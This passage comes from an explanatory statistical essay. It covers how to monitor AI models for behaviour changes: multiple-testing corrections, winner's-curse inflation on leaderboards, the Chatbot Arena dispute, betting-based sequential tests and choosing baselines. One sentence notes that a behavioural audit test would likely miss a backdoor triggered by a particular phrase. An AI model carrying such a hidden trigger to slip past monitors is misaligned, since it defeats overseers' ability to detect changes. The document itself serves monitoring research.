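If real changes have a spread of 2 points, the threshold is 17.5 points, even higher than Bonferroni's. If their spread is 10 points, the threshold falls to 8.4, close to the uncorrected test's. This threshold depends on how much real change there is, rather than on how many combinations the monitor tests, as Bonferroni's does. The monitor therefore flags fewer changes as real ones become rarer and smaller.

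A multilevel model can also account for which AI model each shift belongs to. Suppose the 20 real changes all belong to one updated AI model with 50 combinations. Its shifts average 4 points, so the analyst pulls them toward 4 instead of zero, and pulls less strongly because they vary more. A 12.5-point shift there becomes about 9 points, while a shift of the same size in the seven AI models that didn't change becomes almost nothing. This automatically achieves what analyzing each AI model separately did in the previous section.

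The argument is weaker for a monitor than for the education studies that Gelman and colleagues had in mind. Many combinations may have changed by exactly zero, and a statistical model that assumes a single bell curve would hide a rare large change. With only a few models or metrics, the data also give a poor estimate of how much they vary. Researchers can replace the bell curve with a more realistic prior, but then they have to defend that choice, whereas a p-value from shuffled data doesn't require a prior.

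According to Mudd and colleagues, if an analyst tests many different changes and reports those that pass, the shrunken estimates need no further correction, provided that the prior is right. Selection depends only on the measured shifts, which the estimates already take into account. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a correct prior, the errors in the selected results averaged zero. But if the analyst tests the same change several times and keeps only the results that pass, the estimate does need correcting. For example, an analyst who asks about abortion in ten wordings and publishes only the largest shift can't treat that shift as an ordinary draw from the prior. The analyst has to include all ten wordings in the statistical model.

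### Intervals that allow for selection

An analyst may want to show a range without relying on a prior. The usual 95% interval around a 17.5-point shift runs from 9.7 to 25.3 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95% of the time if the analyst chose the combination in advance, but less than 60% of the time for the largest shift in the wave with 20 real rises.

A simple remedy is to widen every interval until all 400 are likely to be correct at once. With the Bonferroni threshold, the interval becomes 17.5 ± 15.3, or about 2 to 33 points. It remains valid however the analyst chooses which combination to report, but it is wide because the guarantee also covers the other 399 combinations.

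*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) instead corrects the estimate using what the selection implies about the measurement. If the runner-up shifted by 15 points, the winner must have measured more than 15 to be selected. The analyst therefore looks for the real changes that would make a measurement of 17.5 unsurprising among measurements above 15. If the winning shift was a rise, this gives an interval of about −7 to 25 points and a central estimate of 14.4. The interval extends far below zero because, when two shifts are nearly tied, a modest real change with a lot of luck explains the result almost as well as a large change does. If the runner-up had shifted by only 12 points, the interval would be about 5 to 25.

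The economists also propose a hybrid interval (unrelated to Meta's hybrid) for cases where the largest measured changes are close in size. It includes only values within a slightly wider version of the simultaneous interval, which in this example keeps the lower end from falling below about zero. These methods guarantee that the interval contains the real change as often as stated, whatever the real changes are. Shrinkage can give a much narrower range, but only if the prior is about right.

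Benjamini and Yekutieli suggested in 2005 that when an analyst reports a list of changes, the width of each confidence interval should depend on how many are reported. If a monitor uses Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% and reports five of its 400 shifts, each interval should extend about 13 points on either side of the estimate. If the tests are independent, at most 10% of the published intervals will then miss the true value on average.

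### Inflated scores on AI leaderboards

Leaderboards offer the best direct evidence of the winner's curse in measurements of AI. They rank models by their scores on a limited set of tasks, so the top score tends to be too high for the same reason as the top shift. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks. ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art", the usual term for a record score.)

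Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, where AI systems try to fix 500 real software problems. The February 2026 leaderboard had 173 systems, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. The researchers corrected the scores with a *bootstrap*, which simulates new benchmarks by redrawing tasks from the existing one:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every system's result on each.
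2. Rank the systems on this smaller test and note which comes first.
3. Subtract that system's score on the full benchmark from its score on the smaller test. The difference shows how much luck helped it win.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), because luck matters less on the full benchmark than on the smaller one.

Redrawing only 268 tasks (500 to the power of 0.9) makes noise larger relative to the observed gaps between the leaders, so near-equal systems trade places more nearly as they would on a new benchmark. Redrawing all 500 would treat those gaps as real, although luck produced part of them.

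The two leaders' score was inflated by an estimated 0.9 points, so their corrected score is 78.3%. On the other benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench (988 tasks) to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench (50 tasks). It exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14.

These amounts are small, but the differences that make news are small too. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9. Many record-setting margins were therefore no larger than the inflation to expect from selection. This doesn't mean that those seven records were luck, because Xu and colleagues compared them with the inflation of the 2026 leaders, not with each record's own.

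It is also uncertain which system is best. The benchmark couldn't clearly separate the top 13 of the 173 systems. *The Leaderboard Lottery* found similar uncertainty in simulations based on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the top-ranked model was truly the best at most 58% of the time. A list had to contain between 8 and 35 models to include the best one with 95% confidence.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The average error for first place fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. They also simulated benchmarks with known true scores:

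| Correction | Average inflation left in the top score | Typical error in the top score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Empirical Bayes shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Bootstrap with all tasks | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Repeated splitting into halves | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

The bootstrap removes most of the average inflation but much less of the typical error, because no correction can isolate the luck in a particular winner's score. Shrinkage probably did poorly here because the 173 systems range from weak to very strong. A single prior wide enough to cover them all barely shrinks the leaders' estimates, even though the leaders are close together. The earlier problem was the opposite, where a narrow prior hid a 30-point change.

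The bootstrap can subtract too much. In a simulation of two models with a true gap of 10 points, luck added less than 0.01 points to the winner's score, but the bootstrap subtracted 0.18. It can also subtract too little when there are few tasks. When Xu and colleagues chose winners on 25 LiveBench tasks, the top score was 7.8 points too high and the correction removed only 4.6. A monitor could apply the same method to shifts by redrawing prompts, but ten prompts per set would be too few. The correction covers only the luck of which tasks are on the test, not random variation in the answers, a biased judge, or developers who submit many versions and publish one.

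### Tuning on the test

Developers often try many prompts for the same model and report the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the developers chose the prompt using the same test questions, this score measures how well the winning prompt did on those questions, whereas a user wants to know how well the whole process of tuning and choosing will work on new ones.

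The SIREN method starts after the tuning is finished. The analyst freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a separate pool of questions, which a program splits at random into two parts. The program uses one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to score the weighted result. It repeats this with many splits and averages the scores. To calculate the margin of error, it randomly reweights the questions, which captures the uncertainty in both the scores and the choice of prompt. In tests with eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using SIREN could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

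SIREN's number can also be lower than the true performance of the best prompt. In the main experiments, the weights are so even that a prompt scoring 80% gets 52.5% of the weight against 47.5% for one scoring 70%. The result is therefore close to the average of the shortlist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may differ from the performance of the prompt the developer would use. They use gradual weights because their proof doesn't cover a rule that picks the top scorer.

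The same problem arises when the team running a monitor tries several definitions of "refusal" and keeps the one that shows the clearest change. The team can instead choose the definition using half of the prompts and measure the change on the other half, although each half gives a noisier result than the full set would.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In 2025, a public argument arose over how much a developer can gain by testing many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Many of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

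They proved that choosing the best of N versions inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. If F(x) is the chance that one version scores below x, the chance that all N do is F(x)^N, and the expected gain is

∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

This is positive whenever scores vary. To test it, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

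Arena, which runs the site, replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so nothing unusual had happened. That is correct, since a 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But it doesn't address the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

The real disagreement is over the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues give two results from their simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. Arena's own analysis found about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the scores follow a bell curve, each figure implies how much the versions' scores must vary:

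| Source | Versions tested | Gain | Standard deviation of scores that this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | 100 points | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 points | 27 points |
| Arena | 50 | 11 points | 5 points |

With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so Arena's figure is plausible for identical versions. In Singh and colleagues' live test, the standard error was about 11 points, so choosing the best of 27 identical versions would add about 21 points. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that differ in quality.

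Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this distinction. It argues that the simulation mixed real differences between versions with random error, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena has the stronger case on how much luck inflates a score. But Singh and colleagues were also concerned about fairness. A company that can test 27 versions can find the one that suits Arena's voters best, which gives it an advantage over a rival that submits only one. In another simulation, the weaker of two model families ranked higher because its developer could choose among several versions. Arena says every developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows.

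Votes cast after a model's release dilute the inflation only gradually if the old votes still count, although Arena argues that they make it disappear. If a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena has said that it will mark the model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. A model that enters with 2,000 votes from private testing would still have about half of the inflation when it lost the label, because half of its votes would be old.

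A reader can't make any of these corrections without knowing how many versions the developer tried. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that Arena permanently publish the score of every version it tests, including those a company decides not to release.

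## Checking the same model again and again

The corrections so far cover a single wave, but a monitor runs many. A monitor that runs a wave every two weeks and holds every headline to a global p-value of 5% still has a 74% chance of at least one false headline in a year if no model ever changes (1 − 0.95^26).

For a single combination, the growth depends on what each test compares:

| What each 5% test compares | 1 look | 10 looks | 100 looks | 365 looks |
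|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two new samples every time | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| A new sample with the same baseline sample | 5% | 29% | 78% | 97% |
| All answers so far with a known old rate | 5% | 19% | 37% | about 46% |

Tests against one baseline sample share its noise, so their false alarms tend to cluster. Tests of a growing pool reuse most of the same answers each time. Both effects slow the rise in the chance of a false alarm, but with enough tests it still approaches 100% in every row.

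GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, part of the documentation for a software package, simulates repeated checks over 100 batches. The true error rate stays at 30%, the alarm threshold is 35%, and the allowed chance of a false alarm over the whole run is 20%. When a fresh confidence interval was calculated for each batch, the chance of a false alarm passed 20% before the run ended, even though the true error rate was 5 points below the threshold. With methods designed for repeated checks, it stayed near zero.

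*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same with real scores from an LLM judge. A test at the 5% level, rerun on a rolling window after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one data set and 67% on another. Each stream had about 240 observations. A method based on betting, explained below, raised a false alarm in 3% of unchanged streams.

### Two standards for false alarms

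A monitor can limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, for example to 5% over its whole life. Alternatively, it can allow false alarms but set the average time until one occurs, which statisticians call the *average run length*.

This standard is common in *change detection*, the problem of noticing as quickly as possible that a stream of data has changed. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the study of that problem to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside fixed limits. It ignores earlier measurements, so it can take very long to notice a small change. E. S. Page's *CUSUM* chart (short for "cumulative sum") adds up evidence over time:

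W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log(f₁(x_n) / f₀(x_n)))

Here f₀ is the probability of the latest answer if nothing has changed, and f₁ is its probability after the change the chart is designed to detect. Suppose a model's old refusal rate is known to be 20% and the chart is designed to detect a rise to 25%. Each refusal adds 0.22 to the score and every other answer subtracts 0.065. The score can't fall below zero, so a long period without a change doesn't delay the detection of a later one. If the chart raises an alarm when the score passes b, the average run length is at least e^b answers.

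The running example would need 800 charts, one for rises and one for falls in each of the 400 combinations. Each chart covers 5,200 answers a year. To average at most one false alarm a year across all of them, b has to be about 15.2. A real 5-point rise then takes about ten waves to detect. A Bonferroni test of each wave against the same known rate produces a similar number of false alarms but takes about 36 waves, or well over a year, to detect the same rise. CUSUM is most useful for small changes that persist, because the wave-by-wave test detects a 10-point rise in two or three waves, while CUSUM takes three or four.

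Having a finite average run length conflicts with controlling the false discovery rate. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any method with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes. In that case, someone who waits for the first alarm and reports it has a false discovery rate of 100%. Raising the average run length to 10,000 observations delays the report but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

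### Betting against "no change"

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm requires a different kind of evidence from a p-value. One way to build this evidence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each answer, bets against "no change" at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed.

Suppose the old refusal rate is 20% and the gambler suspects a large rise. One fair bet multiplies the gambler's money by 2.5 after a refusal and by 0.625 after any other answer. If the rate is still 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. Here is a short run:

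| Answer | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | refused | $2.50 |
| 2 | answered | $1.56 |
| 3 | refused | $3.91 |
| 4 | answered | $2.44 |
| 5 | refused | $6.10 |
| 6 | refused | $15.26 |
| 7 | answered | $9.54 |
| 8 | refused | $23.84 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α dollars, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α. For an α of 5%, the threshold is $20, so the alarm comes at the eighth answer.

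*Ville's inequality* guarantees that this works. If many gamblers each start with $1, bet on unchanged models and quit on reaching $20, their average wealth can't exceed $1, because the bets are fair. If more than 5% of them ever reached $20, those gamblers alone would bring the average above $1, so at most 5% can. This limit holds however many answers there are and whenever anyone looks, so the monitor can check after every answer indefinitely.

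An *e-value* is any measure of evidence that can't be negative and averages at most 1 when there is no real change. The gambler's wealth is an *e-process*, which means it is still an e-value whenever someone decides to stop. The bets can follow a simple formula:

multiplier = 1 + λ × (x − m)

Here x is the new score, between 0 and 1, m is the old average, and λ is the size of the bet. The example uses λ = 1.875, with x = 1 for a refusal. Li uses bets of this form and adjusts λ as scores come in, which is allowed as long as λ depends only on earlier scores. A badly chosen λ delays detection but doesn't add false alarms.

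The gambler needs more answers to detect smaller changes. With bets sized for a rise from 20% to 30%, the gambler takes about 106 answers to reach $20 if a rise of that size begins when the betting does. To cover rises and falls in all 400 combinations, the monitor can apply a Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold to $16,000. Detection then takes about 340 answers, or less than two waves, and the 5% limit also covers every later wave.

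Late changes take longer to detect. A gambler who keeps making bets sized for a 5-point rise needs about 400 answers to reach $20 if the rise happens on the first day. If it happens after six months, the gambler typically has about a hundred-millionth of a dollar left and needs about 2,900 answers, or 14 waves, to reach $20. Smaller bets during quiet periods reduce the loss, but some of the delay remains.

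*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by giving up the lifetime limit. In one version, the gambler gets a new dollar before every answer, so earlier losses hardly matter. When nothing has changed, the average wealth after n answers is at most n dollars instead of $1. An alarm at $1,000 therefore gives an average run length of at least 1,000 observations, even when the observations aren't independent. The researchers applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins from 2010 to 2018, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

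A lifetime limit suits a specific question with serious consequences, such as whether a company has altered a model since a regulator approved it. A false accusation would be harmful, and the comparison has a clear starting point. An average run length suits a public monitor whose operators expect models to change repeatedly and treat each alarm as a reason to collect more data. They should tell readers how many false alarms to expect per year.

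### A betting test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned this kind of betting into a test for exactly that regulator. They presented it at the AI conference ICLR in 2025. The auditor sends each prompt to the approved model and to the current one, and a program scores both answers between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. Each pair of scores then multiplies the auditor's wealth by

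(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here b is the approved model's score and b′ is the current model's. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier batches which scores tell the two models apart. Its output stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so no bet can lose everything. If the models behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the bets are fair. The network can also learn to bet on a change in the share of extremely toxic answers, even if the average toxicity stays the same.

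The *tolerance*, ε, allows for changes too small to matter. It works like a fee on each bet, so the wealth tends to grow only when the network's average advantage is larger than ε. With ε = 0, the test checks for any change.

In the main toxicity experiment, the researchers trained three open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on harmful answers and saved ten versions of each along the way. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, to detect more heavily altered versions.

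Richter and colleagues also trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of mostly harmless tasks, such as mathematics or translation. This training made the model's answers more toxic. They set ε to 0.0038, the distance they measured after changing only Llama 3's sampling settings, such as temperature. The test flagged all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. One of the five had become more toxic than a version they had deliberately trained to refuse less.

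In the translation experiment, the tolerance was how much Llama 3 8B changed when its prompt included a few worked examples. The test compared that model with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model whose translations scored 0.297 on a standard quality measure, against Llama's 0.168. It detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. With larger models, the test failed to detect a similar gap. Aya scored 0.123 and Llama 0.079, but worked examples had raised Llama's score to 0.121, so the difference between the models fell within the tolerance. The tolerance should therefore be based on how large a change matters, rather than on the effect of an alteration that is convenient to measure.

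To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each of three unchanged models with itself in 24 runs of up to 4,000 samples. The betting test raised one false alarm in the 72 runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, raised four when repeated after every batch of 25 samples. The rates per model were 4.2%, 0% and 0% for betting, and 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% for KS. A difference of three runs could easily be luck, and four false alarms in 72 runs is surprisingly few for a test repeated up to 160 times per run. The KS test doesn't account for both samples using the same prompts, which probably lowered its false alarm count here. The betting test's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust it than these results.

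The method needs new answers from the old model, which a public monitor can't get if the company has withdrawn that model. An auditor could store answers in advance, but would have to stop testing when the stored answers ran out. The method is also likely to miss isolated changes, such as a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that only a particular phrase triggers.

### Drift detectors in continuous use

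Companies often monitor the data going into their AI systems with detectors designed for a single comparison. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, an ICLR workshop paper, Singh (2026) ran five of these detectors daily for 30 simulated days. (This is not the Singh of the Chatbot Arena study.) The data came from Adult Income, which has about 30,000 records with 14 features such as age and occupation. In the first experiment, every daily batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. In the second, Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years.

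| Detector | What it compares | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 200 | Days with a real 20-year shift detected, batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | The share of records in each of ten bins | 30 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | Whether a classifier can tell new records from old | 3.0 | 0.4 | 46% |
| KS | The largest gap between two cumulative distributions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 90% |
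| Least-squares density difference (LSDD) | The estimated difference between two densities | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | How similar records are within and between samples | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |

(The figures are averages over five repetitions.)

PSI raised so many false alarms on small batches because its usual alarm threshold, 0.2, is the same for every sample size. With 50 records in ten bins, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 per feature, so on almost any day at least one of the 14 features exceeds 0.2. The false alarms disappeared in batches of 300 records or more. A behavior monitor that flags every change above a fixed number of points is also prone to false alarms when samples are small.

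MMD was very quiet, but it also missed every shift in age that Singh tried.

The study is much weaker evidence about corrections. Singh concludes that Bonferroni substantially reduced false alarms, but the appendix gives identical results with and without it at every batch size. A 5% test should also raise an alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, several times more often than KS, LSDD and MMD did. These tests evidently ran at a stricter level than the stated 5%, with or without the correction.

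### Testing many combinations indefinitely

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which a monitor might use to limit the share of false alarms in its list, requires all the p-values at once, but the monitor has to publish each wave's list before the next wave's p-values are available.

Splitting a 5% false-alarm allowance evenly across a year's 10,400 tests would raise the threshold for flagging a change from 15.3 points to 18.3 and cut the chance of detecting a real 10-point rise in any one wave from 9% to 2%. A monitor with no end date would have to give later tests smaller and smaller shares of the allowance, until it could detect almost nothing.

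*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods that avoid this by restoring some of the budget. In *alpha-investing*, each test uses part of the budget and each discovery adds to it. A longer list of discoveries can contain more false alarms without exceeding the target share, so the monitor can run more tests.

The *LORD* method adds up the p-value thresholds of all the tests so far, which gives an upper estimate of the number of false alarms. It keeps this total at or below the target share of the discoveries. With a 10% target and five discoveries, the thresholds can add up to at most 0.5. Each new discovery raises this limit by 0.1, and LORD spreads the increase over future tests, with the largest amounts going to the next few.

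*SAFFRON* also estimates how many of the tests involve no real change, much as Storey's method does for a single list. It starts with a smaller error budget, but tests with p-values below a cutoff such as 0.5 don't use any of it. This leaves more of the budget for later tests when many changes are real.

Robertson and colleagues compared the methods on 172,328 tests of whether switching off particular genes affected mice, in the order that laboratories ran the experiments. A fixed budget that shrank over time would have yielded 795 discoveries, compared with 8,517 for LORD++, an improved LORD, and 14,268 for SAFFRON. Benjamini–Hochberg yielded 12,907, but it can be applied only once all the results are in. Nobody knows how many of these discoveries were false. A monitor could also use versions that treat each wave as a batch, which detect more than methods that take one test at a time.

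The usual proofs require independent tests, but a monitor's tests are linked over time. If every wave uses the same baseline sample, an unusually low baseline can make the same combination appear to have risen in wave after wave. Each false discovery then adds to the budget, which makes the next one more likely. If the baseline is instead the previous wave, a high reading tends to produce a false rise followed by a false fall.

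In simulations that Robertson and colleagues review, SAFFRON exceeded its target when two-sided tests had correlations of plus or minus 0.5 and few effects were real. The excess grew as the number of tests rose from 100 to 1,000. LORD++ did not exceed its target. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) proves that both methods work under local positive dependence, where only nearby tests are linked. A permanent baseline sample links all of a combination's tests, however far apart they are.

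Real changes can also lead to false alarms. If one combination changes permanently and the monitor keeps comparing it with its old baseline, the monitor may count the same change as a new discovery in all 26 waves of a year. At a 10% target, those discoveries would allow about 2.6 false alarms elsewhere. The monitor should count the change once, then stop testing that combination until it has a new baseline.

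Long quiet periods have the opposite effect, known as *alpha-death*. The budget runs down until the monitor can detect only very large changes. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) addresses both problems by giving recent discoveries more weight than old ones. Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. To keep the false discovery rate below 10% over an expected 26 waves, a monitor would set the limit at 10%/26 per wave. Their method combines e-detectors with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. It allows correlated combinations if each e-detector stays valid when the decision to stop uses data from all of them.

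### Choosing a baseline

All of these methods compare new answers with a baseline. The previous wave is a poor baseline for detecting gradual change. If a refusal rate rises by 1 point per wave, each step is only a quarter of a standard error, so the monitor will probably never flag the rise, even after it totals 10 points. A rolling average has a milder form of the same problem, because the average shifts as the model drifts.

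A fixed baseline avoids this, but any error in it affects every later comparison. Suppose the refusal rate measured in the baseline wave was 5.7 points too low by chance, as it would be in about one wave in forty. An unchanged model would then fail the 5% test in 22% of later waves instead of 5%.

Pooling several early waves into the baseline reduces such errors. With ten waves, the standard error of each later shift falls from 4 points to about 3, and the chance that a 5% test detects a real 10-point rise increases from about 70% to 92%. The extra answers have to be collected only once. Pooling ten waves also averages out disturbances that affect a whole wave. All ten should come from one known version of the model.

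Even a baseline pooled over ten waves has a standard error of 0.9 points, and a gambler who adapts to the data will eventually detect a small error in it and raise an alarm. The monitor can bet against "at most 22%" instead of "exactly 20%", so that an error of 1 or 2 points doesn't count as a change.

The judge also has to stay fixed, or the monitor needs a way to detect when the judge changes. Li detects such changes by having the current judge repeatedly rescore an *anchor set* of old answers, which people scored before monitoring began. A separate betting process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.

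There have to be enough anchors, and they have to be rescored often enough. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, using 200 anchors and rescoring one for every five new items revealed the change in all 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on another. Using 50 anchors and rescoring one for every twenty items revealed it in only 4 of 60 runs on each data set. In a test with a simulated harsher judge, the sparse anchors registered the change so slowly that the method wrongly attributed it to the monitored system in 48 of 60 runs on the first data set.

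Changing the baseline after looking at the results is another form of selection. Suppose an analyst has twelve earlier waves and compares the latest one with whichever gives the largest shift. If nothing has changed, the chance of a significant result is about 32% instead of 5%. Readers who see "Refusals are up 9 points since March" may not realize that the analyst chose March from several possible baselines because it was low. Dropping an "unusual" wave from the baseline can similarly raise the false alarm rate if the analyst does it only after seeing which waves keep the result from being significant.

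People monitoring a model sometimes need a new baseline, most obviously when a company releases a new version. They can safely reset the baseline after events that don't depend on their own measurements, such as an announced release, if they wrote down the rule for doing so in advance.

When a monitor resets after an alarm, its new baseline should come from waves after the one that set off the alarm. Because of the winner's curse, using the alarm wave itself would make the next wave look like a reversal. Each reset also gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) notes that a betting test's guarantee covers only the period up to the next reset, so a lifetime limit has to be divided among the periods. A monitor with a 5% lifetime limit could allow 2.5% for the first period, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous period's limit for each one after that.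 The gambler would then need $640 to raise an alarm in the fifth period, compared with $40 in the first.

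## Confirming a flagged change and avoiding missed ones

A monitor can use a scan only to choose which questions to ask again, and base its report on the new answers. Geneticists adopted this design when testing every marker in every person was too expensive. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) describes how they tested some subjects on many markers and the rest on only the most promising ones.

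### Scan, then retest

In the running example with 20 real rises of 10 points, an uncorrected 5% test flags about 33 shifts, of which 14 are real. For each flagged combination, the monitor then collects 800 fresh answers from each of the old and new versions of the model. It should alternate between the versions in one session, so that a server fault or a change of judge affects both.

The standard error falls to 2 points. Shifts caused by noise now average zero, while real ones still average 10 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 33 tests and a rule that a rise must be confirmed as a rise, the threshold is 5.9 points. A real 10-point rise exceeds it 98% of the time, and a shift caused by noise does so about once in 660 times. The monitor therefore confirms about 14 of the 20 real changes, compared with two when it applies Bonferroni to the scan alone.

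The correction can cover 33 tests instead of 400 only because the second test uses new answers. Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, warn that a procedure has to account for its screening stage. If an analyst reused the scan's answers, all 33 shifts would already be inflated at the start of the second test.

The number of answers needed depends on how much data the combinations share. In the running example, five metrics use the same answers, so a full wave takes only 16,000.

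| Method | Answers if nothing changed | Answers with 20 real rises | Real rises found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with 200 answers, Bonferroni | 16,000 | 16,000 | 2 |
| Scan, then retest with 800 per version | up to 48,000 | up to 69,000 | 14 |
| The same, but dropping weak candidates early | up to 28,000 | up to 49,000 | 13 |
| 800 answers for everything, Bonferroni | 64,000 | 64,000 | 17 or 18 |

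A plain retest saves few answers here, and in a wave with many flagged changes it can take more answers than measuring everything precisely. It would save more if every combination needed its own answers. Precise measurement would then take 320,000 answers, while scanning and retesting would take about 133,000.

Dropping weak candidates early saves more. In the third row, the monitor first collects 200 fresh answers per version and continues only if the shift is still at least 4 points in the same direction. This removes 84% of the noise shifts and 7% of the real ones. It can't add false alarms, because it only removes candidates. *Distilled Sensing* (2010) proves that repeating rough checks like this, each time on only the candidates that passed the last one, can reveal much weaker signals than spreading the same effort evenly across all candidates.

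Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used a similar method to find hidden biases in how seven LLMs judged job, loan and university applications. They doubled the sample at each stage and dropped any suspected bias with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance, which saved about a third of the queries. Because each stage built on earlier answers, they applied the Bonferroni correction across every suspected bias that entered testing, including those they later dropped.

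Fresh data can also expose a high rate of false findings. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems search for patterns in other models' behavior, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Without statistical tests, the false discovery rate was between 40% and 95%, depending on the search method. Using half the queries to search and half to test the findings brought the rate down to around the 10% target, but produced 36% fewer true discoveries, on average, for the same number of queries.

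Discarding the scan's answers after the retest wastes some evidence. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that a final test of both stages together has more power, because it uses the strength of the first result as well as the fact that it passed. That test needs its own correction for the selection. The combined data also give a biased estimate of the change's size, as *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* points out. A shift caused only by noise averages 9.4 points when it passes the 5% test. Pooled with a retest that has as many answers as the scan, it would still average 4.7 points, and with a retest four times as large, 1.9.

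A monitor can therefore use all the answers to decide whether something changed, but should use only the fresh answers to estimate the size of the change. It should also avoid ranking the retest results. If 14 real rises of 10 points are retested, the largest new measurement averages 13.4 points, because choosing the largest again favors measurements that random error has pushed up.

### When the old version is gone

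If a company has withdrawn the old version, the monitor can collect new answers only from the current one. Suppose the largest shift is a rise of 12.5 points and is entirely noise. On average, half of the error comes from each wave. Fresh answers correct the new reading, but the old one remains 6.25 points too low, so the retest still shows a rise of about 6 points.

With 800 new answers, the usual formula gives this comparison a standard error of 3.2 points, and the false rise passes a 5% test about half the time. Collecting more answers from the new version increases that rate, up to 64% with an unlimited number, because the analyst measures the old wave's error more precisely. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that this effect is stronger when researchers follow up only the cases they selected on a baseline value, as a retest of flagged combinations does.

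The problem is common. In September 2025, *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how four models chose startup investments, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used. Stated notice periods ranged from zero to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of the promised six.

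Requests for an older model may also be answered by a newer one. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. A monitor that tried to retest the older model would have compared the newer one with itself, found no difference, and dismissed any real change as noise.

A larger baseline reduces the problem, because less of the selected error then comes from the old side:

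| Answers from the old version | Typical largest noise shift among 400 | Expected shift after retesting only the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 800 | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 2,000 (ten waves) | 9.3 points | 0.8 points |

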